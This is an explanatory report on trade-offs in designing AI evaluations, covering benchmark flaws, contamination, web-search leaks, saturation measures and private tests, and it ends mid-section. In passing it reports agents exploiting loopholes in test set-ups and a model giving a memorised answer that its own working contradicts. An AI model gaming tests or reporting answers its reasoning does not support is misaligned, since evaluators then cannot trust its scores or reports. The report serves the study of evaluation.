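# Trade-offs in designing AI evaluations: realism, cost, repeatability and open-endedness

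## What do people want from an AI evaluation, and where do the wants conflict?

An AI evaluation is any procedure for giving an AI system tasks and drawing a conclusion from what it does. In the simplest kind, the system answers a question and a marking rule turns the answer into a score. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and marking rule stay fixed so that people can compare many systems on the same test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights.

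Many newer evaluations test agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that testing an agent always means testing the model and scaffold together. Each attempt by an agent at a task is called a run, and an agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next.

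Developers rely on evaluations the most. According to Anthropic, a team without them learns of failures from user complaints and cannot tell a real decline from noise. When a new model comes out, a team with a good set of tests can switch to it in days, while other teams spend weeks checking it. Scores also help sell models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

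*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, alongside researchers and technical staff. Governments have also begun to write benchmarks into law. The European Union's AI Act relies on them to set accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and to identify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

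These readers want different things. A developer who changed an instruction this morning wants to know by evening whether anything broke. An insurer choosing an assistant wants tasks that resemble the claims it handles. A government worried about misuse needs to know the most a system can do with ample money and help, and an average over a few hundred short tasks may be a poor measure of that.

### Four design aims and a separate choice

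Realism is the degree to which a test's tasks and conditions resemble actual use. Testers also speak of external validity, meaning that a test's results hold outside the test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists external validity as a design principle, along with comparability and cost control. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote the guide for outside testers, who often have little money.

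Cost covers computing, fees for using models, and human time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is less than two dollars a run, but a single full pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with one of the strongest models.

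Repeatability is the degree to which running the same evaluation again gives the same result. The system's output varies between runs, even with deliberate randomness turned off, partly because of how a provider groups requests on its machines. The marking can also vary if a person or another AI model does it.

Open-endedness is how much room a task leaves for different acceptable outcomes. A fully open-ended task has no answer key. Such tasks matter because they require agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by planning, choosing means, noticing errors and recovering from setbacks. Open-endedness and realism often occur together, but they are distinct. A tax return is real work that ideally has one right answer, while a long computer game is artificial and lets the player choose almost every step.

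Test designers must also decide whether to publish the questions. This choice is separate from the four aims. Keeping a quiz secret does not make it more realistic, and a tester could publish or withhold the details of a month-long project just as easily.

### One fault, four tests

The cheapest way to test whether an AI system can fix a fault in a program is a multiple-choice question. For *CodeMMLU*, Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024) built 76 such questions from a collection of small faulty programs. They compared each program with its corrected version to extract the true fix, had language models write plausible wrong fixes, and ran every wrong fix to confirm that it failed. A simple pattern search finds the chosen letter in the model's reply, so marking costs almost nothing and always gives the same verdict on the same reply.

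This design leaves out most of the job, because the model has to recognise a fix but never write one. With four options, a blind guess is also right a quarter of the time. Nguyen Manh and colleagues found that the order of the options affected the answers, and that models did worse on a set of code-writing problems when these were turned into multiple-choice questions. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format.

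The next design gives the model a real code repository, the full set of files behind a program. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, the model receives the original complaint and the code as it stood before the fix, according to the research group Epoch AI. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. One set of automatic tests checks that the fault is gone, and another checks that everything else still works. The model must now find the fault itself, and any patch that passes the tests is accepted, however much it differs from the human one. Marking is still cheap and consistent, but anything the tests leave out, such as whether the next programmer can read the code, doesn't affect the score.

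Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, care about problems that automatic tests can miss. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of frontier models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests. Some of these were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

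METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. All of them pass the automatic tests, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up, since the issues were old and the reviewers lacked their usual checking tools, but the result still gives a sense of how inconsistent expert judgement is. METR adjusted for the 68% rate when it calculated the figure of one half. Expert review is also slow and paid by the hour, and this study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

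The fourth design is a week of real maintenance. Complaints arrive in no particular order, and some are mistaken. The agent has to decide what to fix first, and its earlier changes stay in place, so a careless patch on Monday can cause a fault on Thursday.

Three benchmarks from 2026 approach this by replaying the recorded history of real projects:

- *SWE-CI* (2026) has 100 tasks, each drawn from a stretch of history that averages 233 days and 71 successive changes. The agent works through dozens of rounds, and the score follows whether the program keeps working.
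- *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 12 models and found that scores fell from above 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when the tasks came as a continuous stream.
- *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) uses 100 episodes of three changes each. Each later change is run twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier code and once on top of the agent's own, which separates the difficulty of the task from the trouble the agent has made for itself.

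The fall in *SWE-Milestone* is large enough to suggest that one-off fixes miss something important about maintenance. In a replay, though, no user objects to what the agent did, and no colleague changes the code overnight. Both can happen in a live week, so it can't be repeated exactly. The project will have changed by the time a second agent is tested. Someone must also read through what the agent did, and one week on one project can't separate two agents of similar ability.

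### From single questions to open-world evaluations

The whole field shows the same progression. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges evaluation methods on a five-level scale. Two terms help in reading the scale. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A sandbox is a computer environment that imitates a real setting but is cut off from it.

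| Level | Examples | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn questions | MMLU, GPQA | Broad, cheap check of knowledge | Increasingly saturated; far from how people use models |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard | Captures more nuance | Short exchanges only |
| Agent benchmarks scored by outcome | SWE-bench, WebArena | Realistic tasks with tools | Records whether the agent succeeded, and nothing about how |
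| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time-horizon tests | Exposes errors and shortcuts | Sandboxed, with tasks set in advance |
| Open-world evaluations | Running a small shop; publishing an app on Apple's App Store | Shows what an agent can do at its best on long, messy work | Hard to repeat or standardise |

An open-world evaluation is a study of one or a few long, real tasks, in which testers judge the agent's work mainly by reading its logs. Kapoor and colleagues classify a study by five features: whether it happens in a live setting, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and whether the result rests on close reading or on a single average. No single feature is decisive. In one experiment, Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) in a sandbox. Kapoor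 and colleagues still count it as open-world because it was one very long task that people assessed by examining the work.

The bug-fixing tests fit the scale only roughly. The multiple-choice question is at the bottom, the repository task in the middle and the live week at the top. The maintainers' review is harder to place, because its tasks come from an outcome-only benchmark but people judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar case in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. OpenAI designed it for expert graders, but most published results come from a version graded by an AI model, which is much more like an ordinary benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also present the upper levels as additions to the lower ones, for use when simpler tests are no longer enough, and do not propose replacing benchmarks.

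### Construct validity

A score of 60% on a bug-fixing benchmark measures performance on one set of tasks, but people usually want to know something broader, such as how well the system maintains software. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test's makers claim to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where testers had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

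*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into the ability of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can fail because the task represents the ability poorly or because the metric scores the task poorly. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will cope with large numbers.

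Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% had evidence that they measured what their makers claimed, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review ends with 2024, so it misses newer agent benchmarks, which tend to use more realistic tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark with weak construct validity can overstate and understate ability at the same time. It can overstate ability because any task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a developer can raise the score without a matching gain in messier work. It can understate ability because agents fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a website may block them with a CAPTCHA. Anthropic describes a task that required a script but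 didn't specify where to save it, although the automatic tests checked one particular location. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Benchmarks also tend to give each task a small budget. The C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on each of several hundred tasks. The score therefore depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a system's best performance by providing money, tools, instructions and help with incidental obstacles.

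The overstatement and the understatement may not cancel out, and readers can't tell from the score alone how large either one is. METR's study contains both. The test scores overstated how many patches the projects would accept. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after criticism, and METR did not treat the rejections as a limit on what agents can do. Better instructions might well have fixed many of the complaints about style.

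### Two conflicts

Published questions spread with their answers and close variants across the internet, where developers collect much of their training data. Models' exposure to this material, called contamination, can raise their scores above what they would achieve on unseen tasks. Withholding the questions lowers the risk. In July, NIST (2026) opened a programme in which developers volunteer their models for tests on data that stays inside a closed NIST environment. But when questions are withheld, outsiders cannot look for broken ones, check the scoring or find out who saw the material beforehand. This opacity means that a buyer or a regulator has to take the tester's word.

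The other conflict is among the four design aims, and eliminating contamination would not resolve it. Realistic evaluations are harder to repeat because live websites, customers and code change between runs. Open-ended evaluations are also harder to repeat because, without an answer key, a person or a model has to judge the result. Anthropic rates grading by ordinary code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but prone to rejecting valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human graders set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. A model judge, an AI model that grades another model's work, can handle free-form answers at lower cost but may grade the same answer differently on a second run.

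Repeatability costs money, because the usual remedy for varying results is more runs, and long realistic tasks are the most expensive to rerun. A tight budget can also influence what people choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating the marking favours abilities that a machine can score easily, so testers may end up measuring a convenient stand-in for the ability they cared about.

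## Why do public tests stop measuring what they were built to measure?

SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, was a standard measure of programming ability for about eighteen months. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI argued in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

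The usual word for this kind of decline is contamination, but four separate problems can cause it, and they need different remedies:

- The test's own questions and answers enter the training data, and the model reproduces them.
- A developer trains the model on tasks that closely resemble the test, so the score rises faster than the broader ability.
- An agent with a web browser finds the answers online during the test.
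- The test has flaws that hardly matter while models fail most tasks, but that dominate the results once models can solve nearly everything solvable.

Flaws in a test mostly lower scores, while leaked answers and training on similar tasks raise them. Both kinds of error can affect the same score, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

### How SWE-bench turns old repairs into tasks

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025). Each task is built from a complaint someone filed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that resolved it. The pull request also supplies the tests used to grade a model's patch. Tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it check whether the patch fixes the problem,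 while tests that passed both times check that the rest of the code still works. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

Building a realistic benchmark this way takes little work, because working programmers have already written the question, the answer and the tests that check it. But they wrote them for one another, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows how this can cause problems with an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. After some discussion the maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning in the exact words they chose. A model that sees only the complaint has almost no chance of producing that wording.

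To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded the task. They flagged vague descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks and selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

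GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark with the best open-source scaffold and 33.2% of the new one. Easier tasks may explain part of the jump, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI still warned that training data drawn from the internet probably included the tasks.

### Flaws that show up near the ceiling

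By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

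The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the test file loads a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its fix. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, a task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes only one of the three bugs that the original pull request fixed, but its tests check all three.

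Flaws like these are hard to notice while models are weak. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and the flawed ones could account for more than four-fifths of those.

These tasks also limit how high a score can go and still be meaningful. If no honest solution can pass the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model in February was already within 14 tasks of that. Any higher score would have to come from lucky guesses about what the tests require or from knowledge of the original repair. This ceiling is rough, because the engineers' category included extremely difficult tasks as well as impossible ones.

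Tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes two studies of this problem. A manual review of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests, and a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified found that 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. METR's maintainers, who also cared about style and project standards, would have rejected far more. Lenient tests inflate scores rather than capping them, so repairing a benchmark can raise or lower its scores.

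The most direct way to measure how much a flaw in a test affects scores is to correct it and run the same model again. Anthropic did this with the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.9% on the original version and 87.8% on the corrected one. A developer has a motive to look for flaws that lower its own model's score, but publishing the correction lets others judge whether it was fair.

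### Test items in the training data

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting was added around version 4.1, which is information found in Django's later release notes. The model may never have been trained on the benchmark's copy of the task, but information about Django's later development was enough for it to pass.

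OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. A model judge rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair from a short snippet of the complaint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and repair from only the task's identification number.

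These examples show that all three had been exposed to at least some of the tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives an idea of how many. Its experiment gave models a task's identification number and a few fragments of the complaint, but not the code, the repair or the tests. Human experts sorted the replies by what the model could recall: nothing useful, the names of the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or actual lines from the repair or tests. For every model, the replies showed clear evidence of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks and contained lines from the repair or tests on more than 18%.

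The 18% figure is more informative because a model that knows Django well might guess from a complaint which file needs work, as an experienced Django programmer might, but is much less likely to guess the exact lines.

A model might have solved a remembered task anyway, so recall alone doesn't show how much contamination raised the score. Memory probably matters most on the flawed tasks, where a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had already seen. So as scores approach the ceiling, a benchmark with both contamination and flawed tasks increasingly rewards models for having seen the tasks before.

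A later result makes this harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's account of how it tested the model, reports a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points above the rough ceiling of 83.6%. The model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it solved all 418 others.

Anthropic argues that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. It had a Claude model estimate the chance that each patch came from memory, looking for verbatim code and distinctive comments and discounting any overlap that a competent programmer would produce. Perhaps OpenAI's engineers judged the tests too harshly, or a strong enough model can work out unwritten requirements from the surrounding code. But a search for copied passages may well miss a single remembered name, which is enough to pass some of the flawed tests.

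Developers also try to keep test items out of the training data in the first place. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used three filters:

- It removed documents containing at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- For longer tasks, it broke each text into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of them with an evaluation.
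- It dropped documents that contained a canary string, an arbitrary run of characters that a test's author adds so that developers can find and exclude the material.

The filters still missed some material from AIME, a school mathematics exam. Rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by other models remained in the training data. One affected question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 made a small mistake in its working and got 27,903/32,768, which would give a sum of 60,671. It still answered 237, which is correct because the right fraction is 109/128. A correct answer that doesn't follow from the working is good evidence of memorization, but memorization can only be detected this way if the model makes a mistake in its working.

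### Training on look-alike tasks

Filters that search for copied text can't detect when a developer has trained a model on new problems in the same style as the test. This training isn't cheating in itself, because practice on bug-fixing tasks can make a model better at fixing bugs, and a company that sells coding assistants has good reason to provide it. But the score can mislead readers who take it as evidence of a wider ability that the practice may not have improved.

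The ARC-AGI puzzles show how hard it is to measure the effect. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company trained the model on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but did not train it specifically for ARC-AGI-2. On the private puzzles, the model scored 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

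Practice may explain some of that gap, but ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each factor contributes. A cleaner experiment would compare two copies of a model, only one of which had practised, on the old test and on a new test of the same ability in a different format. If the practised copy does better only on the old test, it has learned the format. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment because they don't have both copies, so they depend on developers to disclose their training data.

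### SWE-Bench Pro repeats the problem

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer tasks. The same contamination probe had found far fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. But like SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro took its tasks from the recorded history of software projects, along with the tests that programmers had written for their own changes.

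The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious and two separate reviews then examined them. In one review, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and studied past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers looked at each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

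If every one of those broken tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be about 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. This is partly because "broken" included tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass. The agents gave this as the main problem for 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers for 9.4%. If those tasks aren't counted as impossible, the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%, which is still below the best score. Evidently models could pass some of the other broken tasks too, whether by guessing the intended reading, by memory or by exploiting the set-up. Scores can therefore rise above such a ceiling, but a rise beyond that point is weak evidence of better programming.

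*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, went much further than the audit. Its makers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks and closed loopholes that had let agents get around the test. Frontier systems now solve almost every task in the repaired version, and only a subset of hard tasks still separates them. This suggests that flaws in the test caused many of the earlier failures. The makers acknowledge that the original solutions are older than the models and still public, so some of the near-perfect scores may reflect memorization.

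### Answers found on the web during the test

Removing test answers from the training data doesn't stop an agent from finding them on the web. BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions that require long searches. In March 2026 Anthropic reran its checks on Claude Opus 4.6 with a better detector and found 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had answered using leaked material online. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, still got five of its 11 flagged questions right after the same procedure, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

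Rerunning the questions was a good way to measure the effect of the leaks, because an agent may come across a leaked answer it didn't need. The effect here was tiny, but Anthropic's original detector had missed all of these cases, and evaluators can't correct for leaks they haven't detected.

Tests that are much older leak more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use web search to answer questions from six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds of leak: a search may return a site that hosts the benchmark, a page that contains the question or its source but not the answer, or a page that contains both question and answer. They detected the first kind from web addresses, the second from shared text, and the third with a model judge. On a set that people had also checked, the judge found 83.3% of the real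 leaks and raised no false alarms.

Only pages that contained the answer clearly improved the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found such a page for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its answers were right 19% of the time just before it read the page and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no answer as wrong. When a search merely turned up a site that hosts benchmarks, accuracy fell on two of the six benchmarks. The number of visits to such sites, which an earlier study counted, is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

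Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. The estimate is uncertain because they assumed that questions with and without leaks were equally hard, and this part of the study had only 149 questions.

A high leak rate doesn't necessarily have a large effect on scores either. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have added much. MedQA dates from 2021, though, so training data may have raised the 97% score. Another system, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, but its leak rate was 78% on questions written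 from PubMed articles.

Testers can block sites known to post the questions, have a model read every transcript for signs of a leak, or confine all agents to a closed collection of pages. Blocking is never finished because people keep reposting the questions. A closed collection is more dependable and gives every agent the same sources, but it is less like the web people use.

### Measuring saturation

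All of these problems can make the top scores on a benchmark bunch together, and so can real progress. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1. The calculation takes the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divides it by the standard error, an estimate of how much chance could move that gap:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

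R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores written as fractions, and n is the number of tasks. If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to chance, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

The table applies the formula to five models that Anthropic compared in February 2026. Three are Anthropic's (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), and the other two are Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on tasks at the command line.

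| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, highest first (%) | 80.9, 80.8, 80.0, 77.2, 76.2 | 65.4, 64.7, 59.8, 56.2, 51.0 |
| Number of tasks | 500 | 89 |
| Gap between first and fifth | 4.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Standard error | 12.3 points | 22.5 points |
| R | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Index | 0.86 (high) | 0.66 (moderate) |

Terminal-Bench has three times the gap but still comes close to the threshold for high saturation, because it has so few tasks. If it had 500 tasks and the same scores, its index would be 0.38.

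The standard error for a percentage normally uses n, the number of tasks, but this formula uses the square root of n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate their results, but it makes chance variation look much larger than the usual formula would. With n, the index for SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.86 to 0.04. When they used n across their whole collection, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore much better at ranking benchmarks than at counting how many are saturated.

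Subject to that caution, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That difference could be due to chance, but in an analysis of many factors, age and a small number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with age could reflect leaks, training on similar material or models simply improving, among other things, and the study doesn't separate these explanations. The few private benchmarks in the collection were not noticeably less saturated than the public ones.

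The index depends on the current top models as well as the test. If Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% replaces the lowest of the five scores on SWE-bench Verified, the index falls from 0.86 to 0.07. Two months after the benchmark looked saturated, one model scored well above the others. Top models can also cluster far below a perfect score because they share a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but their index can't distinguish it from saturation. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1.

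If a test is sound and the models haven't seen its answers, saturation near 100% means that they have mastered the skill it measures. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro may be an example, although models may have seen the answers to its public tasks. A saturated test is still useful for comparing weaker models and for checking that a new version of a model hasn't lost an old ability.

### The case for public tests

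Nearly everything known about the flaws in SWE-bench comes from people who could open its tasks and read them. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the problems that led to the Verified subset. OpenAI could later audit SWE-Bench Pro, which another company had built, and a third group could repair it. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines. Such checking can be slow. The flaws that OpenAI reported in February 2026 had been publicly visible for eighteen months, and establishing them took several rounds of paid expert review. AI agents have since made the work quicker, as the July audit showed.

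Public questions also let researchers compare models and methods on shared data and build on one another's results, which is why Wang and colleagues call public benchmarks essential even though their paper is about leaks. If every company wrote its own secret test, nobody could compare a score of 70% on one with a score of 75% on another.

Anyone can also rerun an automatically marked public test for little more than the cost of using the model. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and got 57.5% with the scaffold it used for Claude and 64.7% with OpenAI's scaffold. A reader who saw only the first score might have attributed the seven-point shortfall entirely to the model.

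OpenAI nevertheless wants the field to invest in questions that experts write specifically for testing and keep private, with trained people grading the answers. It acknowledges that this takes far more resources than collecting old code fixes from GitHub.

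## Does hiding the questions solve the problem?

In a private test, the tester withholds the questions from the public and, as far as possible, from model developers. The main advantage is that a model can't memorise questions that weren't in its training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a 2023 experiment in which Horace He tried GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

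### How uncertainty changes a developer's choices

Secrecy may also change what developers work on. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which one party sets the terms of a reward and another then decides where to put its effort. In AI evaluation, the tester sets the test, and the developer decides how much effort to put into improving the model and how much into raising only its score.

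In one of these models, published by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in 2018, the tester hides how much each part of a test counts. Suppose a developer has ten weeks to prepare for a test with a coding part and a writing part, and each week spent on a part adds one point to its score. If the developer knows that coding makes up 80% of the final score, ten weeks on coding will add 8 points to that score, and there is little reason to work on writing. Now suppose the tester announces that one part will count for 80% and the other for 20%, without saying which. Ten weeks on coding will then add either 8 points or 2, with equal probability, while five weeks on each part will add a total of 5 points either way.

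The average is 5 points either way, so only a developer who dislikes risk has a reason to split its effort. The result depends on the developer disliking risk and knowing better than the tester which skills come easily to it. A tester with the same knowledge could publish weights that removed any benefit from the shortcut.

Braverman and Garg reached a similar conclusion in 2020 using a different argument. Their model values a test by its accuracy minus the resources people use to adapt to it, and the best achievable result requires some randomness in the scoring. For AI, this would mean drawing new hidden questions each time, which protects against gaming but makes results somewhat less repeatable, because the same AI model might score differently on two attempts.

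Other models in the review give reasons against hiding the questions. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that a hidden rule can make decisions less accurate when the people who set it don't know what those being judged believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when people pool what they learn about a hidden rule within their own groups, some groups end up much better placed to improve than others. The case for hiding a test also depends on whether effort aimed at it is wasted. If a published safety test leads developers to fix real faults, hiding it takes away useful guidance.

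These assumptions may only partly fit AI companies. Developers surely know more about their models than testers do. It is less certain that they dislike risk, because a company that can try many versions and publish only the best one has little to lose from a bad result. The arguments for secrecy also all assume that the questions stay secret.

### How private tests wear out

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send every question there. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American university-entrance exam. Students forget most of the SAT, but a developer can log the full text of every question and later train on it. The tester keeps the answer key, but a developer with the questions can pay experts to answer them. Scale AI, which runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL, tries to reduce this risk by blocking models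 that may already have seen its questions. A developer's promise not to keep the data also helps, although outsiders can't check it. Confidential computing, which seals data off from the owner of the machine that processes it, is one attempt to make that promise unnecessary.

Chatbot Arena gives an idea of how much material a developer can collect this way. Visitors to the website type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered models there. The share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% with one model variant to 19.4% with three.

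A developer can raise its model's score without knowing the exact questions if it knows their style. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena, and tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar requests. As the Arena share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, replied that ArenaHard is scored by a model rather than by human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the human ranking, but it does show that practice on the right kind of request can raise a score substantially without much wider improvement.

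Scores can also reveal information about a private test. Adaptive overfitting happens when a developer uses its results to decide what to submit next, until the submissions fit the quirks of those particular questions. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated an extreme case with an attack that requires no skill.

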